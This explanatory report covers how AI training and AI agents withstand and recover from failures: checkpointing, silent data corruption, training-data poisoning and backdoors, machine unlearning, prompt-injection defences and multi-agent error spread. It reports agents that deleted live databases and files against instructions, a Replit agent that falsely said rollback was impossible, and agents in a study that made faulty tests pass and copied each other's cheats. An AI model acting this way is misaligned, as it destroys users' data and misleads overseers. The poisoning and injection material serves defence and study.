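
The least training time is lost when the interval between saves is T = √(2cM), where c is how long each save stops training and M is the average time between failures. Beam's first stage had 103 recoveries in 20.2 days, or about one every 280 minutes. If each save stopped training for a minute, the best interval would be about 24 minutes, and about 8.5% of training time would be lost. If each save took only a second, developers could save every three minutes and lose about 1.1%.

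Engineers have therefore worked on saving in the background while training continues. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a standard method stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds per save, while theirs stopped it for at most 0.04 seconds. With their method, they could save after every training step and slow training by less than 1%.

Replacing a GPU before it fails would be better still, but failures are hard to predict. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines 751 kinds of measurement from a run on 504 GPUs, ten of which failed. No single measurement gave a consistent warning.

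Restarting everything after each failure becomes impractical in very large training runs. At about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and each recovery to take 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. They instead divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with less data per step. This cut the interruption to about 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. They tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

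Google's system similarly drops the failed part of the machine, loses tens of seconds, and continues training at about 97% of normal speed while the part recovers. Both are examples of graceful degradation.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a training run on 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average. The share of time spent on useful training fell to 40%, even though the simulated system could continue with fewer chips. That share stayed high when separate groups of chips trained more independently. Nobody has built such a system, so these results are a forecast.

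### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can also return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the GPUs keep combining their results, one wrong number can spread to the whole model.

Developers watch the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Some corruption makes the loss jump or turns it into an invalid number. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) shows that the weights can drift from their correct values while the loss looks much the same as usual.

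Faulty machines are also hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults.

Google's engineers repeat a training step immediately if its measurements look suspicious, then compare the two results. They repeated about 0.25% of steps and found corruption in 6% of those, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. This takes far less computation than having three processors do every calculation and using the majority result, but it can miss corruption that doesn't make a step look suspicious.

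Researchers have tested similar protection on small models. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for potentially harmful weight updates and recompute the latest step when they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors did lasting damage particularly in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model uses. They recompute those calculations and monitor the rest of the model, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

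### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Poisoned data causes no hardware error, and training runs normally. Attackers often poison data to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained 72 models, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain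 percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data.

The backdoor in these tests only made the model produce gibberish, and more complicated behavior might take more poisoned documents. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but the amount depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

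If the result holds for larger models, checking a random sample of the data is a weak defense. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a developer who inspects 100,000 of the documents has about a 22% chance of finding even one poisoned document.

### Four ways to repair a poisoned model

Suppose a hospital learns that someone poisoned the training data of its X-ray classifier. The classifier's developer has four main options.

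| Method | Steps | What the developer needs to know | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Load a checkpoint from before the poisoning, remove the bad data, and repeat the training since then | When the bad data entered, and which data is bad | All the training since that checkpoint | No clean checkpoint may exist |
| Retraining | Remove the bad data and train a new model from the beginning | Which data is bad, but not when it entered | The whole training | Missed examples poison the new model too |
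| Fine-tuning | Continue training the damaged model on trusted examples | Which examples are trustworthy | Usually small | The poison may become weaker without disappearing |
| Machine unlearning | Change the weights to cancel the influence of chosen examples | At least some of the bad data | Usually much less than retraining | Some of the influence may remain, or other answers may get worse |

While the developer works on a repair, the hospital can use an earlier version of the classifier, if someone has kept one.

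All the methods except fine-tuning require the developer to find bad data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can start from a single wrong answer and trace it to the training examples that probably caused it, so that the developer can remove them and retrain.

### What late detection costs

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 5 days, poisoned data enters training on day 12, and someone discovers it on day 40. The checkpoints from days 15 to 40 contain the damage. The last clean one is from day 10, so the developer has to repeat 30 days of training.

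Of those 30 days, 28 are due to late detection and only 2 to the gap between checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Poison found on | Last clean checkpoint | Training to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 days | Day 40 | Day 10 | 30 days |
| Every day | Day 40 | Day 11 | 29 days |
| Every 5 days | Day 20 | Day 10 | 10 days |

Saving checkpoints five times as often reduces the lost training by one day, whereas finding the poisoned data on day 20 reduces it by twenty days. The interval between checkpoints matters much more for hardware crashes, because developers usually notice a crash within minutes.

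The developer must also have kept the old checkpoint. A developer who keeps only the latest three to save space would have copies from days 30, 35 and 40, all of them damaged. A full checkpoint from Beam's first training stage takes up 7.7 terabytes, so keeping every copy is expensive, but a developer can keep one from every week or two.

The example assumes that the poison arrived all at once. Developers usually shuffle their data, and if 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over 40 days, the first would probably appear within a few hours. No useful checkpoint would then be completely clean. The one from day 10 would have been trained on only about 60 of the documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the tests by Souly and colleagues. It might be good enough to continue from if the developer could find and remove the remaining poisoned documents.

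### Does machine unlearning work?

Researchers developed machine unlearning mainly for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data from a trained model. Unlearning could also save a developer from repeating those 30 days of training.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which made the task easier than usual. The attacks included ones that lowered a model's overall accuracy, made it misjudge particular inputs, or planted a backdoor. No method could undo all the attacks, even with a fairly large amount of computing power, and the methods that succeeded varied by task. They concluded that unlearning currently offers "limited benefit over retraining".

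Developers rarely have a complete list. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, therefore varied α, the share of the bad examples that the developer has found:

α = (bad examples found) / (all bad examples)

In the main backdoor tests, 1% of the training images were poisoned. Retraining from the beginning without the identified images had no effect on the backdoor when less than 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. If 350 of 500 poisoned images were found, for example, the remaining 150 would be enough to recreate the backdoor. Retraining can therefore fail as a repair, even though researchers use it as the standard for judging unlearning for privacy.

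Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the bad examples than to the rest of the data, did much better. It removed the backdoor with an α of only 10%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points on one standard dataset and 3 on another. It failed completely in a second kind of test, where half the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs, had been given the other class's label. Goel and colleagues found that this was likely because the wrong labels affected many weights, while the backdoor depended on a few.

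They also tested a backdoor in a classifier that detects cancer in scans of lymph nodes. The results were similar, except that a second method also worked well. This classifier has only two possible labels, so knowing that a label is wrong also reveals the right one. A classifier that sorts X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia has the same advantage.

Later work has improved on these results. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapts Selective Synaptic Dampening for cases where developers have identified only some of the poisoned data. The adapted method removed 93.7% of the poison's effect, compared with 83.4% for the original method and 40.7% for retraining, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) adds new weights to the model, steers the influence of the bad data into them and then deletes those weights. It is designed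 to handle both backdoors and wrong labels.

*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success against poisoning still varied greatly with the type of attack. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing methods as getting worse rapidly when α falls below 80%. That seems too pessimistic about simple backdoors in image classifiers, but it is a fair description of most methods.

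Even an α of 10% can be hard to reach. A developer who checks documents at random has to read about 10% of the data to find 10% of the poison. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, that means reading about 10 million to find 25. Unlearning is more realistic when the developer can trace the poison to a source, such as one website or one contractor.

### Withstanding damage in daily use

A model can also fail after training, when its inputs change or someone tampers with them. One defense is to have it withhold uncertain predictions. The X-ray classifier makes 30 errors in its 500 images a day. If the 50 images with the least certain predictions go to a radiologist, and these include 20 of the errors, the classifier makes only 10 errors on the other 450. Its error rate falls from 6% to 2.2%, but the radiologist has to read 50 images a day.

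Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low works only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Developers can check this by grouping its answers by confidence. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. They have to repeat the check when the images change. Declining to answer offers little protection against a backdoor.

A second defense is to monitor the inputs. Suppose brightness varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 10 units. The average of a day's 500 images varies by about 0.45 units from day to day (10/√500), so a new scanner that makes images 2 units darker would stand out on the first day. Checking a sample of the classifier's answers could take weeks to reveal a small drop in accuracy. But the brightness check doesn't show whether the change affects the diagnoses, and it would miss one altered image among 500.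 It would also miss a change in what the images mean, for example if a new disease caused shadows that look like ordinary pneumonia.

When the inputs have changed permanently, which engineers call drift, going back to an old version doesn't help. The developer has to collect recent images with confirmed diagnoses, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on them, and test the copy on both old and new images before replacing the original. Some systems instead update themselves continuously, which lets them adapt faster but also lets an attacker change them gradually by feeding them a few misleading images at a time.

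### Measuring a model's recovery

In their 2023 review, *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues try to bring these problems into one scheme by classifying the threats to AI systems, the properties that make a system resilient, and the methods for achieving each property. The scheme is useful as a checklist because developers who have prepared only for attacks may notice that their plan doesn't cover drift.

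The scheme is less useful for choosing a repair. If a memory fault changes some of the weights, the hospital can reload them. If an attacker sends a misleading image, the weights are undamaged, so reloading them does not help. After drift, the old weights are intact but out of date. A single resilience score for all three would not show which of these problems a system can handle.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System* reports an experiment with meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt with little further training. Compared with a more conventional method for each problem, meta-learning improved resilience to random memory errors by an average of 5%, and to misleading inputs and changed tasks by 4.8% each. These gains are modest, and the training takes more iterations. The averages also don't show how long a model in real use would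 take to recover.

For a poisoned model, Goel and colleagues' two measures are more informative: accuracy on the inputs that the poison affects, and accuracy on all other inputs. If a backdoor cuts the X-ray classifier's accuracy on images with the trigger from 94% to 5%, a repair that raises it to 80% recovers 84% of the loss (75 of 89 points). But if the repair also lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 94% to 86%, the classifier makes 40 more errors a day, and the repair does more harm than the backdoor did as long as nobody uses the trigger.

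### How can anyone tell that a repaired model is clean?

Engineers can identify hardware faults with fair confidence. Salpekar and colleagues run the same training steps on different machines, with the same data and all randomness switched off. The resulting checkpoints should be identical, so any difference points to a faulty machine.

A poisoned model has no such reference copy unless the developer retrains it without the bad data, and unlearning is supposed to avoid that retraining. Ordinary test images don't help much because they don't contain the trigger. Testing the model on the deleted examples can also mislead because, as Pawelczyk and colleagues point out, a model may do badly on those examples for other reasons and still retain some of their influence.

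They propose a test with planted markers. Before training, the developer adds a small amount of random noise to some examples and keeps a record of it. After unlearning those examples, the developer checks whether the model still shows traces of the noise. For each marked example z, let ξ be the noise, ε its standard deviation, and g the gradient, which describes how the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. The score is

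I(z) = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

The score measures how closely the gradient lines up with the noise. If the model has kept no trace, the scores average about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With 400 markers, the average should then be within about 0.1 of zero (two standard errors, each 1/√400 = 0.05). An average of 0.3 would be strong evidence that the unlearning had failed.

The test needs only one training run, while some earlier tests needed hundreds. But it shows only whether a method can remove the markers. An attacker's poison may be harder to remove, and the developer has to plant the markers before knowing whether there will be anything to repair.

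A developer who has found some of the poisoned examples can also hold some back to test the repair. With 100 known examples, the developer could repair the model using 70 and then try the triggers from the other 30. If any still work, the repair has failed. If none do, that particular attack is probably gone, but the test can't detect a second backdoor with a different trigger. A checkpoint from before the attack is better evidence that the model is clean, as long as the developer can show when the poisoned data arrived and that nobody has altered the checkpoint since.

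## How do AI agents and services keep working when a part of them fails?

An AI agent can do lasting damage even when its model is intact, because it uses tools to delete files, send messages and spend money. Its operator can limit the damage with narrow permissions and undo much of it with backups, but backups can't reverse a payment. Adding more agents or spare models helps less than people often expect, because errors spread between agents and different models tend to make the same mistakes.

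Suppose the hospital with 200 bookings a day, 40 of them urgent, now uses an agent to read patients' emails, change appointments in the database, send text messages and pay for taxis. The service depends on the model, the tools it uses for these tasks, the agent's memory (the notes it keeps between tasks), the provider (the company that runs the model) and the clerks who used to take the bookings. Each of these can fail while the others still work.

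### Limiting what an agent can do

Agents can do damage faster than people can react. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A rate limit, which caps how often an agent can use a tool, would have given people more time to step in. At 20 deletions a minute, the agent would have removed fewer than 40 files in that time.

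Rate limits do little against a single command that erases a whole database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says an agent wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). Limiting permissions is a better defense. The booking agent has to add and change appointments, but its database account doesn't need permission to delete the whole list.

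Narrow permissions also make some mistakes harmless. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). Backups saved only part of the data. An agent with a password for only the test database could have made the same mistake without touching the live data.

Spending limits work in a similar way. If the hospital caps taxi payments at $300 a day and a clerk reviews them every evening, a faulty or hijacked agent can waste at most $300 before someone has a chance to notice.

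Prompt injection needs a different defense, because a language model receives its instructions and the emails it reads as one stream of text. The hospital can separate them by using two models. The first reads the email but has no tools. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the patient's number, the clinic and the preferred date, and an ordinary program rejects any invalid entry. The second model has the tools but receives only the form. An instruction hidden in the email to cancel every appointment can't reach the second model, because the form has no field for it.

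An attacker could still get the first model to enter another patient's number, so the program also has to check that the sender owns the booking. The design also makes the agent less flexible. A request like "any afternoon except when my daughter has school" may not fit the form, and a clerk would then have to handle that email.

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 call for limited access and a way to stop an agent quickly.

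### What rollback restored in the Replit case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. He had instructed the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent's permissions evidently did not enforce the freeze, because it could still run destructive commands.

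The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. According to SFist (2025), Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the database, and it attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

An operator therefore needs a recovery plan that people have written and tested, and shouldn't ask the agent that caused the damage whether recovery is possible. The agent's explanation of its own behavior is also weak evidence. It wrote that it had panicked, but a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. A log of every command, stored where the agent can't alter it, is more useful.

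Replit responded by separating development databases, where agents build and test, from production databases, which hold live data. It also began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Replit's current documentation describes several kinds of recovery.

| What needs restoring | Method | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| Files, development database and the agent's memory | Rollback to a checkpoint | Any checkpoint the agent created |
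| Production database | Point-in-time recovery | Any second in the last 7 days by default, or up to 28 days on some plans |
| Production database | Daily backup, if the customer has turned it on | 7 to 28 days, depending on the plan |
| Payments, emails and changes in other companies' systems | None | Not applicable |

Rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database. This protects live data from a careless rollback, but customers have to restore code and live data separately. If they restore only one, the program may query a column that the database no longer has.

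Restoring a live database can also destroy good data. If the hospital's agent deletes half the appointments at 9:00 and staff notice at 11:00, restoring the database to 8:59 recovers the appointments but erases every booking made in those two hours, or about 40 if the hospital takes 200 bookings in a ten-hour day. Staff should copy the new bookings first, because after a restore, Replit's point-in-time recovery can go further back but not forward. They might not need a full restore, since Replit lets customers look through the earlier data and staff could re-enter what is missing.

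All of this depends on having a good copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work. According to the report, the show can't air.

### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only the systems it covers. If the hospital's agent has paid a taxi company or texted a patient that an appointment is canceled, restoring the database won't reverse the payment or unsend the text. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* advises users to consider the effect on external services before rolling back.

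Rollback can cause new damage by erasing the agent's record of what it has done. Suppose the agent pays for a taxi at 10:05, and staff then restore everything, including its memory, to its 10:00 state. The agent sees the fare as unpaid and pays again. To prevent this, the hospital can keep the payment log outside the part it rolls back and give each payment a unique number so the payment company can refuse a duplicate.

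When an action has already taken effect outside the organization, staff need a second action to make up for it, such as a refund or a corrected text message. These remedies are often imperfect, since a patient who was told that Tuesday's appointment was canceled may have gone to work before the correction arrives.

It is usually easier to make actions reversible from the start. The hospital can have the agent hide canceled appointments for 30 days instead of deleting them, and hold each payment for an hour before sending it. A clerk can approve actions that can't be delayed or reversed. At a minute each, a clerk could realistically check 20 taxi payments a day, but checking all 200 bookings would take more than three hours, and a clerk who approves almost everything may stop reading carefully.

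### How one faulty agent affects a group

Some services divide their work among several agents, so one agent's error can spread to others. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six such systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging the quality of text. Without telling the other agents, they made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

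The systems had three kinds of structure. In a linear group, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, all the agents communicate with each other. In a hierarchical group, a higher-level agent receives the work of several others, which also communicate with each other.

| Structure | Average drop in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Linear | 23.7 points |
| Flat | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | 5.5 points |

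Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. That is a form of redundancy, so the advantage may come less from hierarchy than from having more than one agent do the same work. The comparison also isn't completely even, because each structure had only two systems, and one of the linear systems and one of the flat ones did only programming, the task that suffered most from errors. A hierarchy also has a weak point in the agent that gives the instructions. In two systems that Huang and colleagues examined more closely, errors did more harm when that agent was faulty than when the agent following the instructions was.

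They then tried two repairs, telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. In one linear system, the programming score fell from 76.2 without faults to 43.3 with a faulty agent. Using both repairs raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

The repairs worked well on faults that the other agents could recognize. Without the repairs, a code comment falsely claiming a bug fix could alone lead the agents to accept the faulty code. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the size of the drops probably doesn't apply to current systems, but the question of which agent checks which is still relevant.

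### Do agents copy each other's rule-breaking?

Huang and colleagues planted errors and observed their effect on the group's work. In a newer study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether healthy agents change their own behavior after seeing another agent break a rule. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, a total that counts each agent once for every round it took part in.

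Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted the code.

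Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that most of this difference was caused by one sentence in the teams' instructions, which promised to accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was removed from the teams' instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

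Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example was enough to sway most models, raising GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference may not hold for other models or settings, because Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model tested and Vaid cites another experiment in which an older Claude model copied far more often than an OpenAI model.

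#### Stopping the spread

Catching the cheat afterwards helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheat still cheated. When Vaid added a line to the record saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission, but they can also see in the code a method that passes the test, even after a reviewer has rejected it. Deleting the rejected code from the record might work better, though Vaid didn't test that.

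Early warnings reduced cheating much more. When the record had no labels and one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 with a second warning. But after the check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. An operator should therefore let other agents see an agent's work only after it passes a stricter check, such as tests that the agents can't read.

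Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and nothing carried a label. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

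These results come from programming problems with one deliberately faulty test, and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 16,129 of the agents. They are strong evidence that agents can pick up bad behavior from shared work, but they don't show how often this happens in real services. At the hospital, one agent's shortcut, such as marking patients as contacted without texting them, could end up in a shared file as an example of finished work.

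### Cleaning up an agent's memory

In the same experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next, even with an empty record. Within one conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, at least when nobody had tampered with the notes.

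An attacker might use an email to trick a booking agent into saving the note "Send copies of all confirmations to this address." The agent will keep following the note long after the email is gone, and restarting the agent won't help, because it will read the note again.

Notes are easier to repair than a model's weights because people can read them. If the hospital has recorded where each note came from and when, staff can clean up in four steps:

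1. Stop the agent, and keep a copy of its memory as evidence.
2. Find the false note and the email it came from.
3. Delete every note based on that email, including later notes that the agent derived from the false one.
4. Use the log to find what the agent did while it had the note, and correct that too.

Without those records, staff would have to restore the whole memory to a date before the email. If the email arrived two weeks ago, the agent would lose two weeks of legitimate notes, such as which patients need an interpreter. The fourth step is easy to forget because the agent behaves normally after the third, but strangers may already have received two weeks of patients' appointments.

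### Can other models catch the mistakes?

A hospital might have three models answer the same question and use the majority answer, much like a fault-tolerant computer with three processors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. (This counts two wrong answers as a wrong majority, even if they differ.)

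If all three models instead share half of their errors, they all fail together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which adds about 0.8 percentage points to the majority's error rate. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of cases, more than twice as often as with independent errors. Adding more models cannot bring this rate below 5%.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore provide less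 protection against each other's mistakes, though they also make fewer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, the estimate is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent models, n, is 2.18. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% on this test and beat the majority vote on two similar ones. Some of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, so the models' shared errors may include reasonable readings that most of the human annotators didn't choose.

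Using models from different companies is a common remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of tests on 15 open models, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a different-family pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

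The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept a false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 2.0%.

Sometimes every available model fails on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). Voting or choosing among their answers could not have scored above 94.8%. The true rate is uncertain (roughly 3% to 8%) because there were so few of these problems, and newer models may solve some of them. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen's programs for picking the right model for each question did barely better than always using the best one.

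A short program that confirms that the clinic is open and the patient exists is probably a better check on the booking agent than a third language model. The program can't understand an email, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the models.

### When the model provider goes down

A spare model is more useful against an outage, because it only has to be running when the first one isn't. If a provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a hospital that relies on it alone loses about 44 hours of service a year. With a second, equally reliable provider, the hospital loses only about 13 minutes a year, provided the outages are independent and it can switch instantly.

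AI providers sometimes have long outages. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers had problems for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced them to a routine operating-system update that disconnected many of its GPU servers from the network. Customers who also had an account with another provider could have switched to it.

The independence assumption can fail here too. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare said an internal file had grown too large for its software to load. A hospital that used one company's chatbot as the backup for the other's could have lost both at once. If two providers share a supplier that is down for four hours a year, the 13 minutes become more than four hours.

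Switching models also takes preparation. The second model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the hospital has to test it on real booking tasks beforehand and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. The hospital needs to reserve enough capacity on the second model, because many other customers may switch on the same day. The second model should have the same narrow permissions as the original, or an outage could allow actions that those permissions normally block.

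If no model is available, a simpler system can take over. The hospital could show patients a web form with a list of free appointments, which can't process free text but keeps routine bookings going. People are the last resort, and their number limits how many bookings they can handle. If a clerk needs five minutes per booking, the 40 urgent ones take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so one clerk can handle them in a day. All 200 would take almost 17 hours. Staff can therefore keep the essential function going, provided that the hospital still employs someone who knows how to make a booking and that the phone number doesn't connect callers to the same agent.

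### Ransomware and incident plans

An attacker can also hold an AI service to ransom by encrypting its models, data or memory. *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) describes RAID-AI, a free tool for assessing how well an organization has prepared for such an attack. Behnaz Karimi developed it over two years with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. Both help lead a project at OWASP, a software security nonprofit, on listing the components of AI systems.

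Security staff use a tool to rate their own controls from zero to five. Some controls are general, such as recovery, training and the protection of sensitive data, while others concern an AI system's data, its tools and the environment it runs in. The tool links the controls to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and to goals set by CISA, and produces a report on the weakest areas.

RAID-AI doesn't connect to an organization's systems or check the answers, so a hospital can give itself a five for recovery without ever having restored its agent from a backup. A timed recovery exercise would be better evidence of its ability to recover. The tool is most useful as an agenda for a meeting between security staff and the engineers who run the AI system. It doesn't specifically cover ransomware aimed at agents, though Karimi hopes to develop a version that does.

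Ransomware against AI systems still seems uncommon. Karimi told Poireault that such attacks are "slowly" appearing. One of her examples is a group that claimed in June 2026 to have stolen AI models from the drug company Novo Nordisk. Restoring a backup would not undo such a theft.

Organizations have less guidance for incidents in which the agent itself causes the harm. IR 8621, the report on NIST's May 2026 workshop, covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as areas that need more work, along with responsibilities and developers' readiness.

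The workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, divide the planned guidance into two parts. One updates existing advice on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI, and the other deals with misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. If a hospital's agent cancels 100 appointments, the hospital may not know for hours whether the cause was a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. In either case, it should first stop the agent, save the logs and memory, and have clerks call the urgent patients.
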